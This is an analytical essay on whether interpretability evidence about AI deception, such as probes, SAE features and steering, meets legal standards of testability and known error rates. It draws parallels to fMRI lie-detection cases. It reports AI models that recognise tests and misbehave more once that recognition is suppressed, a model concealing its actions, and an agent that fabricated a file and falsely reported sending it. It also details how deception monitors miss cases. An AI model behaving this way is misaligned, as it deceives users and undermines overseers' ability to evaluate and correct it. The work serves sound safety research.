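Anthropic also tried to measure how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's responses in simulated conversations, and graded the resulting descriptions for signs that the model represented the conversation as a test. They found none in 83.0 percent of responses and unclear signs in 9.4 percent. The remaining 7.6 percent showed test awareness, and in most of these the model had not mentioned it. For comparison, they found unmentioned awareness in only seven of about 2,700 responses from ordinary coding work.

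The company built a probe for the same property, using prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The company put more trust in the cases that both methods flagged.

As with Sonnet 4.5, the researchers suppressed directions related to testing, this time in an early version of the model. Misconduct rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted something harmful. Deception hardly changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

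In the risk update, Anthropic used this result to answer the objection about recognised tests. It relied mainly on monitored records of its staff's real use of the model, which contain no tests to recognise. Because ordinary use is rarely extreme or adversarial, the company relied on its tests for those situations, with the intervention as some evidence that recognition was not hiding misalignment. It therefore judged there was a low risk that test awareness had undermined its conclusions. It also admitted that it had no direct evidence that the intervention would reliably reveal such misalignment, and that it had not used the intervention in its most realistic tests.

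| Example | Instrument | Measurement | Inference | Decision it informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, changes in training | SAE | Features that became more active | No evidence of strategic deception | Assessment before release |
| Sonnet 4.5, suppressed test awareness | Intervention on fourteen directions | Misconduct rose from 0 to at most 8–9 percent | Good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests | Call for more realistic tests |
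| Mythos Preview, cover-ups | SAE features and verbalizer | Concealment features active during the act | The model represented its action as concealment | Cover-ups counted in the risk assessment |
| Mythos Preview, suppressed test awareness | Intervention on three directions | More cooperation with misuse, little more deception | Test awareness is not hiding serious misalignment | Low rating for the risk that the tests mislead |

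### How much the evidence counted

Interpretability had a supporting role in the risk update's judgment of the model's alignment. The update lists an alignment audit, internal use, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities as the sources for that judgment. Interpretability is not listed separately and appears mostly as part of the audit. On earlier models, Anthropic wrote that it was "further reassured by the limited amount" of interpretability work it had done. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had said only that Anthropic "experimented with" interpretability methods. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* calls black-box monitoring, in which a second model reads the outputs, the leading way to detect deception today. It suggests that developers may have unpublished evidence on how well their monitoring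 works.

The claims that rest on this mixture can be very strong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the risk update's conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". No test can directly observe the absence of an unknown propensity. According to Redwood, the update argues that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Lie probes need the same kind of step, from seeing no sign to concluding that a sign would have been seen. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

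Someone who has to act on such a document may not be able to tell how much each piece of evidence contributes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that this is becoming less true because developers work under time pressure and AI can now produce documents that look coherent even when nobody understands them. They propose that the decision-maker also defend the claim that her own understanding is sufficient for the decision. She would have to show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also have to record what she does not understand and whether it matters.

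Another question in the proposal is which simplifications in the argument are "true enough" for the decision. A feature label is presumably one such simplification. Someone relying on the Sonnet 4.5 result should be able to explain what would change if the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" tracked something else.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that was deciding whether to use an AI coding agent. The exercise incorporated an existing Google DeepMind safety case about scheming (an AI covertly pursuing its own aims), and it led them to change both the system and the argument for its safety. They have devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet checked whether those tests work.

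## Can a claim about a model's internals be tested and refuted?

Testability under Daubert has two parts: it must be possible to show that a claim is false, and someone must have tried. Whether a claim about a model's internals meets the first part depends a great deal on how a researcher words it. Take the sentence "this direction represents deception", where the direction might be a probe's list of weights or an SAE feature. It could mean any of three things, and each would need a different refutation:

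| Reading | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe can read from the activations which answers are deceptive | The probe does no better than a baseline that contains no information about deception |
| Use | The model's deceptive answers depend on this direction | Changing this direction, and nothing else, makes no difference to the answers |
| Intent | The direction reflects an aim of making someone believe something false | The direction is just as active when the model is honestly mistaken, or when it writes a liar's lines on request |

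Probe accuracy tests only whether information is present in a model. A probe is a classifier separate from the model, and it can pick up information that the model computes but never uses. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses probing as a method, compares a successful probe to a laboratory test showing that a drug binds to a receptor. The binding result is useful, but it doesn't show that the drug helps the patient.

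### Is the information there?

Even a claim that information is present in a model's activations is harder to refute than it looks. If the activations preserve all the information in the text, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made this point about research on grammar in language models and proposed a way to measure the problem.

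The experiment used ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probe's real task was to give every word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these random tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them itself.

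A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A small neural network, used as a probe, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Because the neural network scored almost as well on the random tags, its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Measuring selectivity also made it less clear which layer of ELMo represented grammar better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 percent, against 96.6 on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first).

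Other researchers soon disagreed about how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted that probes need one, but objected that the control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best probe for such a task only memorises, so it is not much like a probe for grammar. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although a different test had ranked it the most selective.

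Controls are most useful when researchers design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another.

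A researcher could test a deception probe the same way. If the lies in a data set are mostly about money and the honest answers mostly about geography, the researcher can shuffle the labels within each topic, train a control probe on the result, and count only the real probe's advantage over the control. If every lie is about money and every honest answer is about geography, the shuffle changes nothing and the advantage is zero, which is correct because such data can't show whether the probe detects lying or only the topic.

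### The dead salmon

Another kind of baseline keeps the labels and replaces the model. Its nickname comes from a study that used fMRI, the technology Semrau's expert relied on. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis methods of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain that "significantly" predicted the emotional situations.

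The mistake was that the standard methods did not correct for the number of statistical tests. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analyst tests each one. If 50,000 voxels contain only noise, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, about fifty will pass.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has its own version of the dead salmon problem, and that correcting for the number of tests won't be enough to solve it. Their equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has the architecture of a real model but no training, so any account of what it has learned is wrong. They collect studies in which probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and several other methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. One of these studies, *Automated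 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), found that SAEs trained on random networks often got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models.

Random networks can do this because their activations still contain information about the input. A film review full of the word "awful" produces different activations from one full of "wonderful", whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn the difference.

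Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a hypothesis test. The researcher trains one probe on the real model and one on each of B copies with random weights, then computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. Researchers tried this test with 20 random copies of BERT, another language model from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. On a different model, probes for the latitude and longitude of place names beat the random baseline by the final layers.

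The result shows that a probe's better-than-chance accuracy is nearly worthless as evidence about training. It does not show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single copy that matches the real model raises it to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the customary 5 percent threshold. The real model's advantage also grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found evidence of such a representation.

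This test is easy to run on a deception probe if one has the model, and a failure would be hard to explain away because a random network cannot deceive anyone. If a probe on a random network separates lies from honest answers as well as the probe on the real model does, both are probably picking up differences in wording. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar", and a developer who offers a probe as evidence should at least report that it passed.

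### Does the model use it?

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers need a causal intervention. The common ones are ablation, activation patching and steering.

Ablation removes the direction from h, as in the earlier example with three activations. If the model relies on this direction to lie, it should lie less often afterwards.

Activation patching copies something from one run into another. The researcher picks two prompts that differ as little as possible, where the model lies on one and is honest on the other. She runs the lying prompt and saves the activations. Then she runs the honest prompt, and at the chosen layer overwrites its activations with the saved ones. If the model now lies, something in what she copied was enough to cause it. To test the direction alone, she copies only the part along w:

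h′ = h_honest + ((w·h_lie − w·h_honest)/(w·w)) w

The probe now gives the honest run the same score as the lying run, and everything orthogonal to w is unchanged.

Steering doesn't require a second prompt. The researcher adds a multiple of w to h and checks whether the model lies more as the multiple increases. All three interventions need a comparison with random directions, like the one Anthropic made for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

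These are much better tests than probe accuracy, but a determined defender can still explain away a bad result. If ablating the direction leaves the model lying just as often, that ought to refute the claim that the model uses the direction. But the defender can reply that a second pathway took over, since models often have several routes to the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 finding, known as the hydra effect, in which removing an apparently important component left behaviour unchanged because other components compensated. The defender may well be right, but unless she finds the second pathway, no ablation could count against her claim.

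Results that support a claim can also mislead. A large steering edit may push the activations to values that the model never produces on its own, and the model may then behave unpredictably. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* lists further problems with interventions on features. One edit often changes several behaviours, and it may shift one answer while leaving a very similar one unchanged. Several different features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which one does.

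Patching a single direction has a subtler problem. The patch can work by switching on a pathway that the model does not normally use, which Makelov and colleagues called an interpretability illusion. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has two activations. The first is 1 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but would make the later layers produce a lie if it rose. Neither plays any part in the model's ordinary lies. If a researcher patches along w = (1, 1), from a lying run with h = (1, 0) into an honest run with h = (0, 0), the formula gives (0.5, 0.5). The second activation has risen, so the model lies, and the direction looks like the cause of its lying. In this example, the researcher could catch the illusion by patching each activation separately, since neither patch would have any effect.

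### Can an explanation fit any network?

Causal abstraction extends patching from one direction to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for some task and claims that the network implements it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a foundation for interpretability that would help keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to what happens inside the model.

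In the task from Mahale's study, the model must work out who receives something. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". A candidate algorithm stores the order of the names as a single variable and uses it to choose a name. To test whether the network works this way, the researcher takes two sentences with different name orders. In the algorithm, she replaces the variable's value for one sentence with its value for the other and notes which name comes out. She then makes the matching swap inside the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

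To make that swap, she has to know where in the activations the network stores the variable. So she trains a function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activations so that the variable has its own place. After the swap, she applies the map in reverse. Most researchers allow only linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without the restriction.

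Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. The proof assumes, for example, that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input, but they consider these assumptions reasonable. They also trained flexible maps on language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet the maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. Those models had learned no algorithm, so the accuracy must have come from the maps.

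Causal abstraction is still useful. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and improved roughly as the model did. In a separate experiment on a simpler task, one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent accuracy under every kind of map, apparently because even the flexible map was too small to fit it. The theorem also establishes only that a perfect map exists, and such a map might be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data or might fail on new inputs.

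The claim that a network implements an algorithm under some map therefore can't be tested until the map is restricted, for example to a linear map at a given layer that must also work on sentences not used to fit it. Hewitt and Liang had found much the same with probes: the more freedom the researcher has to fit, the less a good fit proves. But there is evidence that models encode some concepts in non-linear ways, and a linear test will miss those. Sutter and colleagues point out that the probing literature never settled how to balance this risk against the risk of allowing too much freedom. They also note that other researchers have answered some earlier criticisms of causal methods, but those answers do not help someone who allows arbitrary maps.

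More than one explanation may pass even a restricted test. This problem is separate from results that change with an analyst's settings. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive studies of very small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. When a proponent shows that her explanation passes, a rival might therefore pass too. The opposing expert should propose a rival and test it.

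### Does the model intend to deceive?

A safety case will often depend on a model's intent, which none of these tests measure. Suppose a researcher finds w by comparing the model's activations for lies with those for honest answers, and steering along w makes the model lie more. w may encode only a tendency to produce that sort of text, so we would expect adding it to produce more lies.

*Who Put the I in AI?* raises this objection to an experiment on claims of consciousness. The experimenters built a direction from the difference between responses that affirmed consciousness and responses that denied it. When they added the direction, the model affirmed consciousness more. According to the paper, this shows that the report depends on "its own representational precursor", but not on any state that the report is about. The paper's standard therefore requires researchers to identify the state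 independently before intervening on it.

To test a claim that a model intends to deceive, researchers might first use only honest conversations to locate how the model represents what its listener knows. They would then edit that representation while the model was lying, so that the model represented the listener as already knowing the truth. A speaker who wants to mislead has no reason to continue once the listener knows the truth. If the lies stopped, that would be decent evidence of intent, and if they continued, the claim of intent would be doubtful. The experiment assumes that researchers can tell which statements are lies, and doing so is itself a serious problem.

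*Who Put the I in AI?* describes one experiment with the right structure, in which the researcher knew the model's internal state before the model reported on it. In 2025 Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected them. Under favourable conditions they did about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false positives. That rate is low, and the experiment tested concepts rather than intentions.

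Feature labels are a problem here as well. In another experiment that the paper discusses, Berg and colleagues found that suppressing features related to deception and role-play made models claim conscious experience far more often, and amplifying those features restored the usual denials. One interpretation is that the denials are a performance. The paper favors the interpretation that models take experiential language from human writing without representing it as a performance. The intervention changed what the models said but didn't settle what the features were for.

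### Is it enough to predict?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. These are its full ratings, from a 2026 position paper, so they are judgments and not measurements:

| Method | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
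| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through concepts that experts chose in advance, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Claims about the model are easy to test because an expert can correct one of the concepts and see whether the diagnosis changes. Developers don't build large language models this way, so the only method rated "yes" for falsifiability is of little use for those models. Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. Researchers often display them as heatmaps, which can be suggestive but rarely come with a claim that could turn out false.

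The "maybe" for probing seems right, because the answer depends on what the proponent claims. A developer can avoid most of the difficulties above by claiming less, for example that "on answers of this kind, the probe flags 90 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest answers" (the numbers are invented). Anyone with suitable labelled answers can check this claim, which could easily be false, without establishing what the model represents, uses or intends. Méloux and colleagues allow for such claims. On their account, an explanation used for prediction needs to hold up on new inputs, and it needs to hold up under intervention only if someone wants to use it to control the model.

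This reply seems correct on Daubert's testability factor, because a purely predictive detector needs no causal claim. But the developer must then claim only that the probe predicts lying, and may be tempted to claim more. If nobody knows why the probe works, there is less reason to expect it to work on a new model or an unfamiliar kind of lie. It might depend on a habit of phrasing that the next round of training removes. Causal evidence that the model needs the direction to lie would be one reason to expect the correlation to last.

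The random-network test matters differently for a predictive detector. A probe that does equally well on a random network may still catch lies well, but it does so from the wording of the answer. A program reading the transcript could probably have done the same, and the developer has no evidence from inside the model to offer.

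## What is the error rate of a deception probe?

A developer who claims only that a probe predicts deception must report how often the prediction is wrong, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Suppose a model deceives its user in one answer in a thousand. A program that labels every answer honest is right 99.9 percent of the time but never catches a lie. A probe that flags 95 percent of the lies and 1 percent of the honest answers is more useful, though it is right only 99 percent of the time.

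Describing a deception probe's errors requires at least two figures, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). *More on Semrau* credited the Sixth Circuit with recognising that any test that sorts people into liars and truth-tellers needs two figures, but found the opinion unclear about which rate was which.

### How many flagged answers are deceptive?

When a probe flags an answer, the reader wants to know how likely that answer is to be deceptive. This depends on both rates and also on the base rate p, the share of all answers that are deceptive. A share TPR·p of all answers are deceptive and flagged, and a share FPR·(1−p) are honest and flagged, so the chance that a flagged answer is deceptive is

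TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1−p))

Take the probe above, with a TPR of 95 percent, an FPR of 1 percent and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are honest and the probe flags 999 of them. That makes 1,094 flagged answers, of which 95, or about 9 percent, are deceptive. The same probe does much better where deception is common:

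| Base rate | Chance that a flagged answer is deceptive | Chance that an unflagged answer is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 1 in 200,000 |

A developer who offers low probe scores as evidence of honesty is relying on the last column. The results there are better, since a low score makes deception roughly twenty times less likely at every base rate. But if the TPR were only 50 percent, a low score would only halve the chance of deception. A probe therefore needs a TPR close to 100 percent to clear a model and a very low FPR to support an accusation.

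### The six percent in Semrau

The formula also shows the error in Laken's claim that when someone says he is telling the truth, a deceptive result is accurate only six percent of the time. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, Laken based the claim on a "6% Specificity". Specificity is the share of honest people who pass, or 1 − FPR, so the FPR was 94 percent.

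That is a fact about honest people. To learn something about people who fail the test, one also needs the TPR and the base rate, and Laken's claim used neither. Suppose that the scan catches every liar and that half of the people in Semrau's position are lying. The chance that someone who fails is lying is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.94 × 0.5) = 0.52

which is 52 percent rather than 6. It would be 6 percent only if fewer than 6 percent of such people were lying to begin with. A test that flags nearly everyone leaves the chance of a lie about where it was, in this case 50 percent before the scan and 52 percent after it. Laken could therefore say that the deceptive result meant little, but he couldn't treat it as a sign that Semrau was honest. As Stranch noted, Laken also put the FPR of fMRI lie detection in general at around 60 to 70 percent. At 65 percent, the calculation gives 61 percent, so failing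 would be weak evidence of lying.

### A high AUROC can hide a weak detector

Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but anyone who uses the probe has to choose one, and AUROC averages over many thresholds that no user would accept. Suppose that 3 percent of honest answers score above every lie and the other 97 percent score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.97, which looks excellent, but a user who can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of honest answers has to set the threshold so high that the probe catches no lies.

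Much current work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one of their simplest designs. They asked the model "Are you being deceptive?" with no other context, and subtracted the activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". The resulting direction is used to score each token of a new response, and the tester combines these scores into one for the whole response. Based on their experiments, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the direction with the opposite sign to the one most people would expect. This is legitimate, but reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so the AUROC and error rate are meaningful only if they come from cases that weren't used to choose the sign.

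A newer experiment shows how far AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold can differ. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressures such as damaged files or notices from someone in authority. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it, and reported that it had sent the label.

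A language model acting as judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had seen and done. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. The highest-scoring token in a run (one complete attempt at a task) set the score for the whole run. They tested the probes on runs by Gemini models:

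| What the probe looked for | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 2% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| False claims, concealment or evasive wording | 0.943 | 7 of 39 (17.9%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

The probe's AUROC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1, but at the strictest threshold it missed four out of five runs with false claims. The activations came from a model that was reading about the deception, not from Gemini, which had committed it. The figures therefore measure how well a probe can audit a transcript, and we can't infer from them whether a probe on Gemini's own activations would have done better or worse.

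### False alarms over a long run

The table mixes two units. Zhang and colleagues counted catches per run but set the FPR per turn, where a turn is one step in the agent's work. Runs averaged 16 turns, and a single false alarm is enough to flag the whole run. If each honest turn has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the probe will flag

1 − 0.98ⁿ

of honest runs that last n turns. That is 28 percent of runs with 16 turns, 33 percent with 20 turns, and 70 percent with 60 turns, the most that the researchers allowed.

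The turns in a run are unlikely to be independent. For example, if long lists of error messages tend to set off the probe, the false alarms will cluster in the runs that contain such lists. With 16 turns per run, the share of honest runs flagged could be as low as 2 percent if the affected runs set off the probe at every turn, or as high as 32 percent if no run has more than one false alarm.

The AUROC can narrow this range, assuming that Zhang and colleagues calculated it on whole runs, as the 37 deceptive and 295 honest cases listed beside it suggest. At the 2 percent threshold, the probe missed 43 percent of the deceptive runs, and any honest run it flagged must have scored higher than all of those. So if it flagged a share F of the honest runs, the honest run scored higher in at least 0.43 × F of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest run. An AUROC of 0.979 means that this happened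 in only 0.021 of pairs, so F is at most about 5 percent, or 14 of the 295 honest runs. The false alarms apparently do cluster, and the probe is better than the calculation with independent turns would suggest. But the argument gives no limit at the 5 percent threshold, because the probe caught every deceptive run there, and it may have flagged many honest ones.

At the 2 percent threshold, the probe flagged 21 deceptive runs and at most 14 honest ones, so at least 60 percent of the flagged runs were deceptive. That share is high partly because deception was common in the test, at 37 of 332 runs. If only one run in a thousand were deceptive and the false positive rate were the full 5 percent, about 1 percent of flagged runs would be deceptive.

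The base rate also varied a lot between models given the same tasks. Among runs on which the judge reached a decision, it found deception in 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks to put agents under pressure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models deceive in ordinary use.

### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports much fuller error figures for probes trained to recognise users' requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A malicious request is easier to label than a lie, so the results probably overstate how well a deception probe could perform, but studies of deception probes could report errors in the same way.

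The researchers tested each method on nine kinds of case and gave an error rate for each kind. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to read each request and classify it. Some of the results:

| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
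| Missed attacks in short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error over all nine kinds | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in very long requests, which its weighted error of 6.18 percent does not show. It averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short malicious passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the average. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

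Taking the highest score lets false alarms accumulate again. One design that uses the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the attacks in long requests, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.88 percent on short ordinary requests to 43.97 percent on long ones. An FPR for such a probe is therefore informative only when reported with the input length.

The weighted error depends on a judgment about how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights make sense for a product with a huge number of innocent users. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might instead count missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, and could then prefer a different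 threshold or probe. If she has the separate error rates, she can at least recalculate the weighted error with her own weights.

The main attraction of the probes is their low cost. They use activations that Gemini has already computed and add very little work, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the request. The researchers also combined the two methods, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the uncertain cases to a language model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide and most overlap, so the exact ranking of the methods is doubtful.

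A second check could also offset much of the effect of a low base rate. In the example with one deceptive answer in a thousand, suppose every flagged answer goes to a second detector with the same 95 percent TPR and 1 percent FPR. If the two detectors err independently, 90 percent of the answers that both flag will be deceptive, up from 9 percent with one detector. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding the second would help much less.

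### How many honest cases does a low error rate need?

A developer may report that a probe raised no false alarms at all in testing. What this is worth depends on the number of honest cases. If the true FPR is q, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent cases is (1−q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1−q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−q) ≈ −3, and for small q, ln(1−q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n. A probe that raises no false alarms on 100 honest cases could still have an FPR of 3 percent. The developer needs about 300 honest cases without a false alarm to support a claim of 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

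Even if a probe had raised no false alarms on AgentDecept's 295 honest runs, its FPR could still have been 1 percent per run. At that rate, more than nine in ten flags are false in the example above. The bound applies to base rates too. The judge found no deception in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5, but even if it made no mistakes, the model's deception rate on such tasks could still be about 0.6 percent, or one run in 160.

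The number of deceptive cases limits the precision of the TPR estimate in the same way. A probe that catches 21 of 37 deceptive runs has a measured TPR of 56.8 percent, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 71 percent. Even if it caught all 37, its true miss rate could still be 8 percent.

This problem was severe in the research on fMRI lie detection. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, researchers reported only thirteen studies between 2001 and 2008, with between five and thirty-one subjects each. A test that classified all thirty-one people correctly could still have an error rate of one in ten. Only three of the studies tried to tell truth from deception within an individual. The others compared group averages, which don't provide an error rate for classifying individuals.

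More turns from the same conversations don't help as much as turns from new ones. If false alarms cluster by conversation, ten thousand turns from fifty conversations are not ten thousand independent trials, and a bound of 3/10,000 on the false alarm rate would be far too low.

### What a full statement would contain

With invented numbers, a usable statement of a probe's error rate might read:

> We fixed the threshold before testing. The probe flagged 190 of 200 deceptive conversations (95%; 95% CI 91–97%) and 12 of 4,000 honest ones (0.3%; 95% CI 0.2–0.5%). If one conversation in a hundred is deceptive, about 76% of flagged conversations will be deceptive, but if only one in a thousand is, that share falls to about 24%.

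The developer would need to add some details for anyone else to rely on it:

- which model produced the activations, and which model produced the answers;
- how the probe combines scores for single tokens or turns into a verdict, and how long the test conversations were;
- separate figures for each kind of deception, and for honest cases that look suspicious, such as a conversation about fraud;
- whether any of the test cases influenced the choice of layer, sign, threshold or random starting point;
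- how the testers knew which conversations were deceptive, and how often they were wrong.

Errors in the labels limit how low an accurate probe's measured error rate can be. If 1 percent of the conversations labeled honest are actually deceptive, a perfect probe will flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 1 percent. AgentDecept's labels come from a language model, so its figures measure agreement with that model's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

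## Do laboratory results hold when the lies are real?

The Sixth Circuit doubted that results from volunteers whom researchers had told to lie would hold for a man facing prison. The same doubt applies to deception probes, because researchers prompted, staged or trained nearly all the lies used to measure their published error rates.

### Volunteers in a scanner

*Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (Kozel et al., 2009), the study that Laken had to explain in court, was designed to resemble a real accusation more closely. Kozel and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to commit a mock crime or not. The saboteurs damaged and stole compact discs that held incriminating video footage. In the scanner, everyone denied the sabotage, so only the saboteurs were lying.

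Everyone also took a simpler test, in which they "stole" a ring or a watch and then denied taking either. That test gave the right answer for 25 of 36 people, and only those 25 counted towards the main result. Among the people the method could classify, it was right about all nine saboteurs but only five of 15 innocent people. The false positive rate was therefore 67 percent, in line with what Laken told the court. With only nine saboteurs, the true miss rate could still be 28 percent, and the nine correct results apply only to people on whom the simpler test had already worked.

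The saboteurs in the experiment lied on instruction about something they had just done, and they had little to lose. Semrau, who faced a real accusation, was older and tired, had far more at stake, and was answering questions about events years in the past. Any of these differences might change brain activity, and nobody had measured by how much.

Someone with a lot to lose may also try to beat the test. In *Lying in the Scanner*, Ganis and colleagues (2011) asked volunteers to conceal that they recognised their own date of birth, and identified every liar from the scans. They then taught volunteers to make tiny finger or toe movements when certain irrelevant dates appeared, and accuracy fell to 33 percent.

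Langleben and Moriarty (2013), in *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection*, argued that properly controlled clinical trials, like those for medical tests, are the way to settle such questions. They regarded the known error rate as the link between the legal and scientific standards, and wanted courts to keep excluding the scans until trials had established that rate. A trial could include many more people who are older, tired or familiar with the countermeasures.

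### Was the model lying at all?

Nobody doubted that Kozel's saboteurs knew what they had done, but it is hard to establish even that much about a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that we lack examples we can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Without them, nobody can measure how often a detector catches strategic deception.

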